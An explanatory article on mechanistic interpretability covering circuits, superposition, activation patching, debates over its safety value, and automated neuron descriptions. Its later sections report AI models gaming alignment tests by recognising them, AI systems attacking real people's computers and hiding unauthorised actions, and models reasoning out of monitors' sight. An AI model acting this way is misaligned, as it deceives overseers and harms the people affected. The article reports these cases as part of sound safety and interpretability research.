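# Mechanistic interpretability: what it had delivered by the end of 2023, and what competition between AI labs does to it

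## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and how

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal parts of neural networks to try to explain how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a huge number of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and an automatic process called training sets them. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. AI companies are interested in the field partly because it might let people inspect a model for dangerous tendencies before relying on it.

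If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, a programmer wrote that feature, and another programmer can find the lines of code responsible. A language model has no such lines for a skill like translation, which emerges during training. The model's developers choose a design for the network, gather text and start the training process, which runs it on one passage after another and adjusts the weights so that the correct next word gets a higher probability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that each unit of the network performs a simple calculation that researchers understand exactly. But they cannot explain why those calculations together produce the behaviour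 people see.

Reverse-engineering means studying a finished product to find out how it works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares reverse-engineering a transformer to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, a long string of machine instructions that people can barely follow. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. It adds that the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

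Researchers who skip this work risk wrongly assuming that a network does a task the way a person would. For example, to add 9 and 5 on a clock face, a person adds the numbers and subtracts twelve to get 2. A small network trained on a task of this kind learned to use Fourier transforms, which rewrite numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers recognised the method only after examining the network's internal computations.

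### One sentence inside a transformer

Almost all current large language models use a network design called the transformer. Suppose such a model receives the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and has to predict what comes next.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (for simplicity, take each token to be a word). It then looks up a list of numbers for each token, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. At this point the list for "in" contains nothing about towers or France. A model that stopped here could predict the next word only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues show that the best it could do is learn which words tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

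The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer computes something from the list for each word and adds the result to that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it, a layer's result stays available to every later layer unless another layer cancels it out.

A layer contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information from earlier words to the current one, and heads are the only part of a transformer that passes information between words. For the word "in", a head assigns a share of attention to each word so far, makes a transformed copy of each word's list, and adds up the copies in proportion to the shares. It then adds the result to the residual stream of "in". If nearly all the attention falls on "Tower", the head in effect copies something about "Tower"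 to "in".

Neurons work on one word at a time. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its own weights, sums the products, and applies a simple rule to the total; in the plainest version, a negative total becomes zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The larger it is, the more strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers back into the residual stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. (Researchers also use "activation" more loosely, for any number that a network computes on the way to its output, including the output of a head.)

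After the last layer, the model converts the list for "in" into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should get the highest probability. Only heads move information between words, so at least one head must bring something about the Eiffel Tower to "in". It is harder to determine where the link to Paris comes from. A well-known hypothesis by Kevin Meng and colleagues is that it comes from neurons in the middle layers, at the last word of the landmark's name.

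### Features, circuits and neurons with several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or, in a language model, the fact that a text is in French. The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature, active when the property is present and inactive otherwise. But a feature can also correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across neurons, such as high activation in one, low activation in a second and none in a third.

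A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes several in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons detects cars by combining features from earlier layers. Its weights favor windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, so a person can roughly tell from the weights how it detects a car. The team also studied curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. They set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, following their explanation of how it worked, and the handmade version behaved much like the trained one, which is good evidence that the explanation was not badly wrong.

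Other neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, and researchers call them polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that researchers can't examine one by one.

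To explain this, Olah and colleagues proposed superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. They thought they had seen an example in the layer after the car detector. The car feature had no neuron of its own there and seemed to be spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs one fewer neuron.

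Both examples are now in dispute. In October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdrew the reading of the car circuit that he and Olah had found in 2019, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination of dog neurons. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he has also changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron and now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In 2020 the team had explicitly rejected the idea that the neuron responded to a shared shape, because the images they generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

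"Polysemantic" describes what researchers observe when they look at a neuron, and superposition is one hypothesis about the cause. The observation also depends on which aspect of the neuron they examine. Most earlier work examined what activates neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons in language models add to the output, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

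### Ablation and activation patching

An explanation of what a head or neuron does is only a guess until researchers test it by intervening in the network. The oldest way to do this is ablation, which means switching off a part and seeing what changes. Researchers can set the part's activations to zero or replace them with their average over many inputs. Using the average is slightly better because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If the model no longer predicts "Paris" when a certain head is ablated, that head mattered for the prediction.

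Ablation can show that a part of the model mattered without showing what it mattered for. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" carries several pieces of information: the sentence is in English, it states a fact about a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a part that handles any one of these can affect the answer.

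Activation patching is more selective. Researchers copy an internal activation from one run of a model into another, to see whether it carries the behaviour they care about. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and the answer changes.
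3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but researchers overwrite the activation of one part with the saved one from the clean run.

If the patch restores the output "Paris", the patched part carries information about which landmark it is. The language and the type of sentence are the same in both prompts, so they can't explain the change.

The usual measure is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Take some invented numbers. In the clean run the difference is 3.0. For the corrupted run, researchers blur the words "Eiffel Tower" with random noise, which leaves the two scores almost level, at 0.2. They then patch in one head and the difference rises to 2.4. The patch has restored

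(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.4 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.79

or about 79% of the effect. A result of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it brought the clean behaviour back in full. (With the Colosseum prompt the formula is the same, but the corrupted difference would normally be negative, because "Rome" would score higher.) *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies this formula to models that count the letters in a word, at every layer and every position in the prompt, to map where the relevant information sits.

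A patched activation carries whatever earlier parts of the model contributed to it, so the 79% does not measure the head's own share of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". If researchers run a corrupted prompt of random words and patch in the neuron's clean activation, "Prize" returns. Patching in only the head's clean output does not restore it, because the word "Peace" is still missing. The head still matters, since patching a corrupted activation into the clean run at either the head or the neuron destroys the answer. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

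Knocking out an important attention head can also make it look less important than it was, because in some models a backup head that was not doing the task starts to do it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this made up for about 70% of the lost performance.

The choice of corruption also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda retested Meng's hypothesis about factual recall on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Random noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as the one they got by swapping in another landmark. They recommend the swap because noise may push the network into states it never enters in normal use.

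After many such tests, researchers may have a candidate circuit. They can then corrupt everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when run alone.

### Origins and neighbouring methods

The field began with image recognition. Olah worked on it first at Google and then at OpenAI, and in 2018 he first tried to explain neurons through their weights. *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, made three deliberately speculative claims: networks consist of understandable features, weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits recur across networks. It opened a series of articles that ran until April 2021.

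By then Olah, Amodei and others had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, where they turned to language models. Anthropic publishes this research on a page called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which lists the OpenAI series as its forerunner and the December 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues as its first. That paper studied toy transformers with at most two layers, which had attention heads but no neurons. The team admitted to much less success with neurons in language models and called this a major weakness of the work.

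A separate community of language researchers had already been studying the internals of language models for years. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace this community back to 2016 and argue that mechanistic interpretability researchers have often reinvented its methods. They also explain that Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant method for image models. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect an output. One might show that a network's "cat" label depended on the ears, but not what the network computed from the ears or whether it would do the same with another cat. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that some saliency methods produce highlights that can be independent of the model they are supposed to explain. Many people now apply the term "mechanistic interpretability" to any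 study of a model's internals.

Behavioural testers give a model inputs and judge its outputs, without examining its internals. This can reveal a good deal, but only about the cases they try. Amodei thinks the method is weakest at detecting deceit, and compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer doesn't solve this problem, because that text is also an output. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which the written reasoning did not fully match the process that produced the answer.

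## Three views of whether the effort will pay

People disagree about whether studying a model's internals can make up for the weaknesses of behavioural tests and written reasoning. Some hope to reverse-engineer whole networks, or enough of each one to certify it as safe. Sceptics expect the work to keep producing attractive examples but little that anyone can use. Others want to apply partial evidence from inside a model to particular safety problems now, without waiting for a full explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards this third approach during 2025, and Anthropic's did so during 2026.

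### Full reverse-engineering

The hope rests on three claims in *Zoom In*, about features, circuits and universality. Olah and colleagues modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong, but the team thought it was worth stating a strong version of an idea even if it might turn out to be wrong.

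After thousands of hours studying neurons, the team believed that features were typically understandable. Their best evidence came from curve detectors. Images generated to excite one of these neurons contained curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. When the team rotated a photograph, the neuron's activation gradually fell and another neuron, tuned to the next angle, became active. Neurons in later layers used the curve detectors' output to detect circles and spirals. These tests could have missed a rare second trigger, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all the results.

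They also found neurons that nobody had thought to look for. One family responds to boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. This is reassuring, because researchers who find only what they expected may be fooling themselves.

The claim about circuits is that people can also understand the connections between features. In one circuit spanning four layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate, mirrored pathways. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to either. This surprised the team, because the network could have relied on a jumble of fur, eyes and snouts instead. Anyone who claims to understand such a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights, which makes their claim falsifiable. But people learn little about a whole model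 from a claim about a dozen neurons. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. They did not show that this was possible, and the rest of the programme depends on it.

They had the least evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. Curve detectors and the blurred-edge neurons had turned up in several image networks, but the team called this evidence anecdotal. The claim matters because, if features recur, researchers can build up a catalogue, something like a periodic table, and each new model takes less work than the last. Otherwise, they would have to pick a few important models and, as the team put it, "hope they stop changing every year".

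Three years later this had become Anthropic's strategy. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet". The company did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. If the problem were easy, existing training methods might already be enough, and if it were impossible, the job would be to prove that and raise the alarm. Interpretability mattered most between these extremes, towards the harder end.

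The case for the bet is that a model that passes every test, including "honeypot" tests that tempt it to misbehave, may be safe or may only be acting safe. Anthropic thought telling these cases apart would be very difficult with interpretability but nearly impossible without it. This is a good argument partly because interpretability doesn't have to be likely to work, only more likely than the alternatives. The company hoped people would eventually be able to audit a model, much as they review code, and either find what is unsafe or give strong guarantees that nothing is. It also committed to changing direction if other work looked more promising.

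In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described what might become possible if researchers could overcome superposition. He admitted that the longer path to studying very large models had often been unclear.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who later led Google DeepMind's team, made a broader case in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which lists about twenty ways the research might help. Auditors could look for deception, other safety researchers could see what their training methods had changed, regulators would have something to check, and scientists might learn new facts from what a model had learned. Having many routes makes the research less dependent on any one of them, but most need tools that work on large models, so they would tend to fail together.

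By 2025 Amodei was comparing the goal to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that let users get round its safeguards, retrain it, and then check whether the problem had gone, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. He also expected benefits outside safety, for example in mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous, so even a scan that found problems would be useful.

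Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would "bet strongly" that it would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so a reliable way to diagnose such AI may well come years after the AI itself.

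The most ambitious version of the bet, a guarantee that a model is safe, pays only if all of the following hold:

1. Most of what a network computes breaks down into parts that people can understand. A readable tenth would not do.
2. Researchers can find those parts, even if the network stores them on top of one another.
3. They can work out how the parts combine. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so machines would have to do nearly all of this work.
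4. Whatever the explanation leaves out is harmless. If it covers 95% of a model's computation, a tendency to deceive could sit in the other 5%.
5. The evidence stays independent of training. If a company trained a model until its "deception" feature went quiet, the model might simply learn to deceive without that feature.
6. The tools arrive before the dangerous models do, and companies hold back a model that fails.

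If each of the six conditions independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The 80% is an invented figure, and the conditions aren't really independent, since progress on finding the parts would help with connecting them. Still, all six together can be unlikely to hold even when each one looks fairly likely.

Amodei answers the fifth problem by comparing interpretability to a test set, the examples that developers keep out of training so that they can measure a model honestly. On this view, companies should be very hesitant to train production models directly on what interpretability tools report. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often during one training run, because each change they make in response leaks a little of the test into the training. He also denies that the race is all or nothing, since every advance lets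 people diagnose a few more faults. That is true of diagnosis, but a guarantee needs the whole chain.

### The sceptics

Critics of the field make four complaints, which often get mixed up. They say that researchers pick easy cases, that the work has not produced useful tools, that it describes networks at the wrong level, and that it is too slow.

In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and judged that the usual way of doing this research was largely unproductive. One problem was how researchers presented evidence. A team finds a neuron with a pleasing explanation, shows the best examples and relies on the reader's intuition to accept it, without reporting how many other neurons it looked at and gave up on. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, repeated this criticism in *The Engineer's Interpretability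 Sequence* (2023) and added that many celebrated results came from tiny networks doing toy tasks.

Olah and colleagues had already answered the charge that their research was too qualitative. They argued that Robert Hooke's microscope drawings, including the first picture of a cell, were also qualitative and changed biology. This is a fair defence of looking closely, but a weaker one of generalising from a few good specimens. The comparison is also limited because Hooke was not trying to certify anything as safe.

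A better answer came from Casper's own sequence. He trained two small networks on secret rules and challenged readers to recover the rules from the networks' internals. Within three months, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published a solution for one of them, an image network. Casper had set the problem, so the solvers had not picked an easy case for themselves, though the network was still tiny.

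The complaint about useful tools is harder to answer. Casper proposed to judge interpretability as an engineer would: if someone has to find and fix a fault in a real system, would they reach for this tool over the alternatives? One way to find out is to plant a known fault and see whether the tool leads people to it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), worked through Nanda's list and argued that other methods looked more promising for most of the jobs on it. He thought that auditing a model for deception, the most important entry, was out of reach. (He also feared that the research might do harm by helping people build more capable AI.)

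Supporters have conceded much of this. Amodei asks "So what?" of the field's discoveries and admits that there is still a gap between theory and practical value. He points to an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. This is close to the test that Casper wanted, but Amodei doesn't claim that the teams needed the tools, and an engineer would want to know whether they did.

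Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to the basic approach. They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which the patterns that matter appear at a large scale and do not reduce to a short list of mechanisms. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of the information in a large model. They would rather start with broad patterns of activation that correspond to something like honesty, and leave aside how individual neurons produce them. Segerie had a related worry that deception may have no dedicated part in the network, and could instead emerge from many steps that each look innocent.

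*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on cells. Researchers do have better access to a network than to a brain, since they can run the same input a thousand times and change a single number each time. But the network's mechanisms emerged in training, so having built it helps less than it seems to, and perfect access doesn't make a long explanation any shorter. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about compression, the best hope for reverse-engineers is that networks are repetitive enough for a few patterns to account for a large share of the computation. Olah and colleagues had already suggested that recurring patterns in circuits might prove more important than any individual circuit.

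The remaining issue is speed. Amodei says researchers worked mostly on image networks from 2014 to 2020. Companies now release new language models much faster than anyone can analyze the old ones. By his figures, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, which is at most about 3% of the total if even a small model holds a billion.

Supporters reply that the field's past speed is a poor guide to its future speed. Amodei says that a year before he wrote, nobody could trace a network's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it. AI systems already help to label features, so the number of human experts may not be the limit for much longer. This seems to be the supporters' best reply, but AI can also speed up the building of the next model, so interpretability might still not catch up.

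### Pragmatic interpretability

Nanda, who had collected all those reasons for hope in 2022, changed his mind about the most ambitious ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees that some people want, though he thought the field had already produced things that were useful for safety. He called himself a "big convert" to probes, which he said were boring but worked. Probes are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful.

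On 1 December 2025 he and seven colleagues announced that their team had changed course. Their post, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, gives two sets of reasons. One is disappointment with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both their own and other people's. They name several obstacles:

- Superposition may spread a feature across several layers as well as several neurons.
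- Sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers train to separate overlapping features, reproduce a model's activations only approximately, and the error shows no sign of going away.
- Backup parts often make up for an ablated one, which muddies the result.
- Current models reason at length, use software tools and act over many turns. A circuit that explains one predicted word covers a tiny piece of that.

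Some researchers try to avoid these problems by building models that are understandable from the start. The team saw progress in this work but no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough to use in the most advanced models.

The team's other reasons are more optimistic. Models now do things worth investigating, and the team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then used a technique called steering. They subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting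 prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This worked without an explanation of how the model recognised that it was being tested. The DeepMind team cautions that in work like this it is hard to verify that the change comes from lower suspicion and not from a side effect of altering the model.

The team drew up a procedure from cases like this one. Researchers start with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping future models from acting differently under test. They cannot experiment on future models, so they choose a "proxy task", such as suppressing the behaviour in a current model that shows it. They try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only when those fail. The procedure still allows work driven by curiosity, but the team aims to stop after two weeks and look for a task that can confirm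 what it has found.

The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how closely they reproduced activations and how few features they needed. The scores got better, but the team couldn't say what a lower error meant for its goals.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that picks up only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would score very well on an easy test but miss a model that deceives strategically. So the team wants researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own measures. It calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't claim that it is useless or should stop. It thinks people should judge this work, like everything else, by what it achieves on real tasks.

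Some readers thought this gave up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can say in advance what the most important discoveries will be useful for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to plan theirs around what would work within ten years. The commenter thought much of the AI safety field had stopped even trying to solve the problem. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and thanked Nanda for publicly changing course.

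The strength of the Newton argument depends largely on how soon powerful AI arrives. The DeepMind team puts enough probability on it arriving within two to five years that it especially values work that produces useful results in that time. A deep theory that takes twenty years would then come too late to help. Someone confident that powerful AI is decades away should worry more about what this approach will miss. Even in that case, the team thinks frequent testing against reality would speed up research, because long-term progress usually comes through shorter steps.

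Anthropic's team made a similar move a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term agenda of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Over the past year, the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also took up research that describes what models do at other levels of abstraction, which brings it a little closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

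Lindsey's first reason is the likely demand for interpretability tools. Safety staff can learn a lot by reading what a model writes as it reasons, but he expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning stops being informative, people will need tools that inspect activations directly.

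Investigations also create demand for interpretability. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic wants to know why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted or which details of the situation drove its decision. These are natural questions for interpretability researchers.

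The DeepMind team stresses what reverse-engineering failed to deliver, while Lindsey opens with the work that is now waiting. Both teams still do some basic science. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would change direction if the evidence pointed elsewhere, and it has now done so. The change does not necessarily rule out the 2027 goal, because a tool can detect most of a model's problems without explaining most of the model. But it makes the "code review" of 2023, with its strong guarantees, look much further off.

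### Where the views part

Reverse-engineers disagree among themselves about whether individual neurons make sense. In 2020 Olah and colleagues thought most of the neurons they studied did. Amodei, looking back on Anthropic's early work with language models, calls the vast majority an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts. But in October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in current language models have one main function, and that the outlook for the field may be far better than he had feared. In November Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can describe neurons concisely and predict how they will fire. If they are right, some of the pessimism of 2025 came from studying networks with poor tools. A sceptic would ask how accurate such descriptions are on text the researchers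 did not choose.

The three views differ on whether researchers need to untangle a model's concepts. Amodei thinks models mix billions of concepts together and that researchers must separate them first. The DeepMind team accepts that this mixing, called superposition, is a problem, but doubts that current methods will solve it. Cammarata, who has withdrawn his reading of the car circuit, thinks researchers can study the network directly. The dispute matters because much of the field's effort has gone into building tools to separate concepts.

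All three camps agree that researchers have explained some small circuits. Reverse-engineers expect these explanations to join up as automation improves, while Hendrycks and Hiscott expect them to stay isolated. The DeepMind team doubts that explaining one step is enough to understand a model that takes thousands of steps, uses outside tools and responds to the results.

Researchers disagree even about how to measure usefulness. Casper and the DeepMind team judge a method by whether it helps with a real task more than a simpler method would. Olah and colleagues complained in 2020 that researchers too often asked whether a method was useful and too seldom whether it revealed something true. A monitor can be useful even if nobody knows why it works, but it may stop working unnoticed when the model changes. Researchers pursuing full reverse-engineering hoped to understand models well enough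 to foresee such failures.

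## Can single neurons be explained in words?

Reverse-engineering a network would be much easier if a person could describe what each neuron does in one sentence. Before 2023 researchers mostly checked this by hand, a few neurons at a time, and critics could fairly say that they were picking their best examples. In May 2023 a team at OpenAI automated the work and ran it on every neuron of a language model. Most of the descriptions were bad, and much of the field turned to other units of analysis. In the autumn of 2026 researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic went back to neurons and reached almost the opposite conclusion. But the two groups studied different models and judged descriptions by different standards, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

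### GPT-4 describes 307,200 neurons

The model in OpenAI's experiment was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, a far more capable model, to write a description of each neuron and then to test it. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, later tried to improve the method and set out how it works:

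1. Researchers run 60,000 excerpts from GPT-2's training text, each 64 tokens long, through the model and record how strongly the neuron activates on every token.
2. They pick the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations and give them to GPT-4, with the activation next to each token. GPT-4 writes a short description, for example "color-related words".
3. GPT-4 then gets the description and some excerpts it has not seen, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. This step is the simulation.
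4. Researchers compute the correlation between the simulated activations and the real ones, which gives the explanation score. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that the simulation is no help.

Take five tokens on which a neuron's real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and suppose that GPT-4 simulates 0, 1, 7, 0 and 0 (the numbers are invented). The real activations average 2 and the simulated ones 1.6. To get the correlation, subtract each list's average from its entries, multiply the two lists together token by token, and add up the products, which gives 40. Then divide by a term that corrects for how widely each list varies:

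40 / √(48 × 37.2) = 40 / 42.3 ≈ 0.95

Here 48 and 37.2 are the sums of the squared differences from the average, for the real and the simulated list.

A score of 0.95 is excellent, but nearly all of it comes from the third token. GPT-4 predicted some activity on the second token, where there was none, and missed the activity on the fifth. Over the four tokens other than the third, the correlation is −0.33, which is worse than chance. OpenAI was careful to claim only that a score of at least 0.8 meant the description accounted, according to GPT-4, for "most of the neuron's top-activating behavior".

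The choice of test excerpts makes the problem worse. The score came from ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how this can miss an error. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to the years 2000 and 2001, when it responds only to 2000. The five strongest excerpts all contain 2000, so they fit the description. The error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains 2001. If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the description can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

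Even by this forgiving measure, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 in the published data, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI judged most of the well-explained neurons to be not very interesting. Lee and colleagues applied the original method to ten random neurons from every layer and got an average score of 0.12. On a larger random sample, with the older GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the average was 0.10. They had to use a weaker model than GPT-4 for the simulation, which probably lowered both figures, so the averages in the original experiment may have been higher.

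The 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers. OpenAI also found that the method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. This made the method less promising for the most advanced models.

Scores also depended on the explainer. They rose as OpenAI used more capable models to write the descriptions, and people still wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Lee and colleagues got GPT-3.5 up to 0.12, level with GPT-4, just by changing how they presented the excerpts. The original prompt put a number after every token, which makes the text hard to follow. Theirs gave the plain text and then a list of the most active tokens. (GPT-4 gained almost nothing from the same change.)

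A low score may therefore mean that the neuron has no simple function, or that it has one the explainer missed. OpenAI's team could raise scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them, so at least some low scores were due to poor explanations, though the experiment could not show how many.

Even a description with a perfect score would have covered only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, but the description would be the same in both cases.

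### Descriptions that fail on other text

Researchers at Google had already found a related problem with BERT, a language model from 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated a unit they called neuron 221. Among questions from the website Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described a character taking something out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have written a confident description of neuron 221 that did not fit the Wikipedia passages or the novels.

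Other units behaved similarly. The team picked 25 at random and had two annotators look for patterns in the ten sentences that activated each one most. The annotators also looked at random sets of sentences, without knowing which sets were which. Both saw a pattern for 80% of the units, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the pattern changed with the source of the text, and the average unit had 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

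The most worrying result came from a control that repeated the exercise with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units with no expected meaning. Annotators agreed on a pattern for 82% of them. A striking pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a special role, because most random directions produce one too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences far along any direction therefore form a cluster that resemble each other, and the cluster differs between collections of text because each collection occupies its own region. They did find some genuine trends, in which a word became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. In novels alone, 27% of the unit-word pairs they checked had such a trend, and 7.4% had one that also appeared in one of the Wikipedia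 collections.

These "neurons" were the individual numbers in BERT's final output, which belong to the residual stream, whereas OpenAI described hidden units. The percentages therefore don't apply to GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's team also started from top examples in one body of text, so the warning about that method still applies, although GPT-2's training text is much more varied than a set of Quora questions.

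Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions of 300 neurons. They chose the neurons at random from those whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, which were the method's best results. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed twenty words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. The team also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and checked whether the description covered them.

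The neurons activated on 64% of the examples that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. One neuron, described as "days of the week", activated on a sentence about a music class on Wednesday and one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about grocery shopping on Thursday. Another, supposedly for colours, responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

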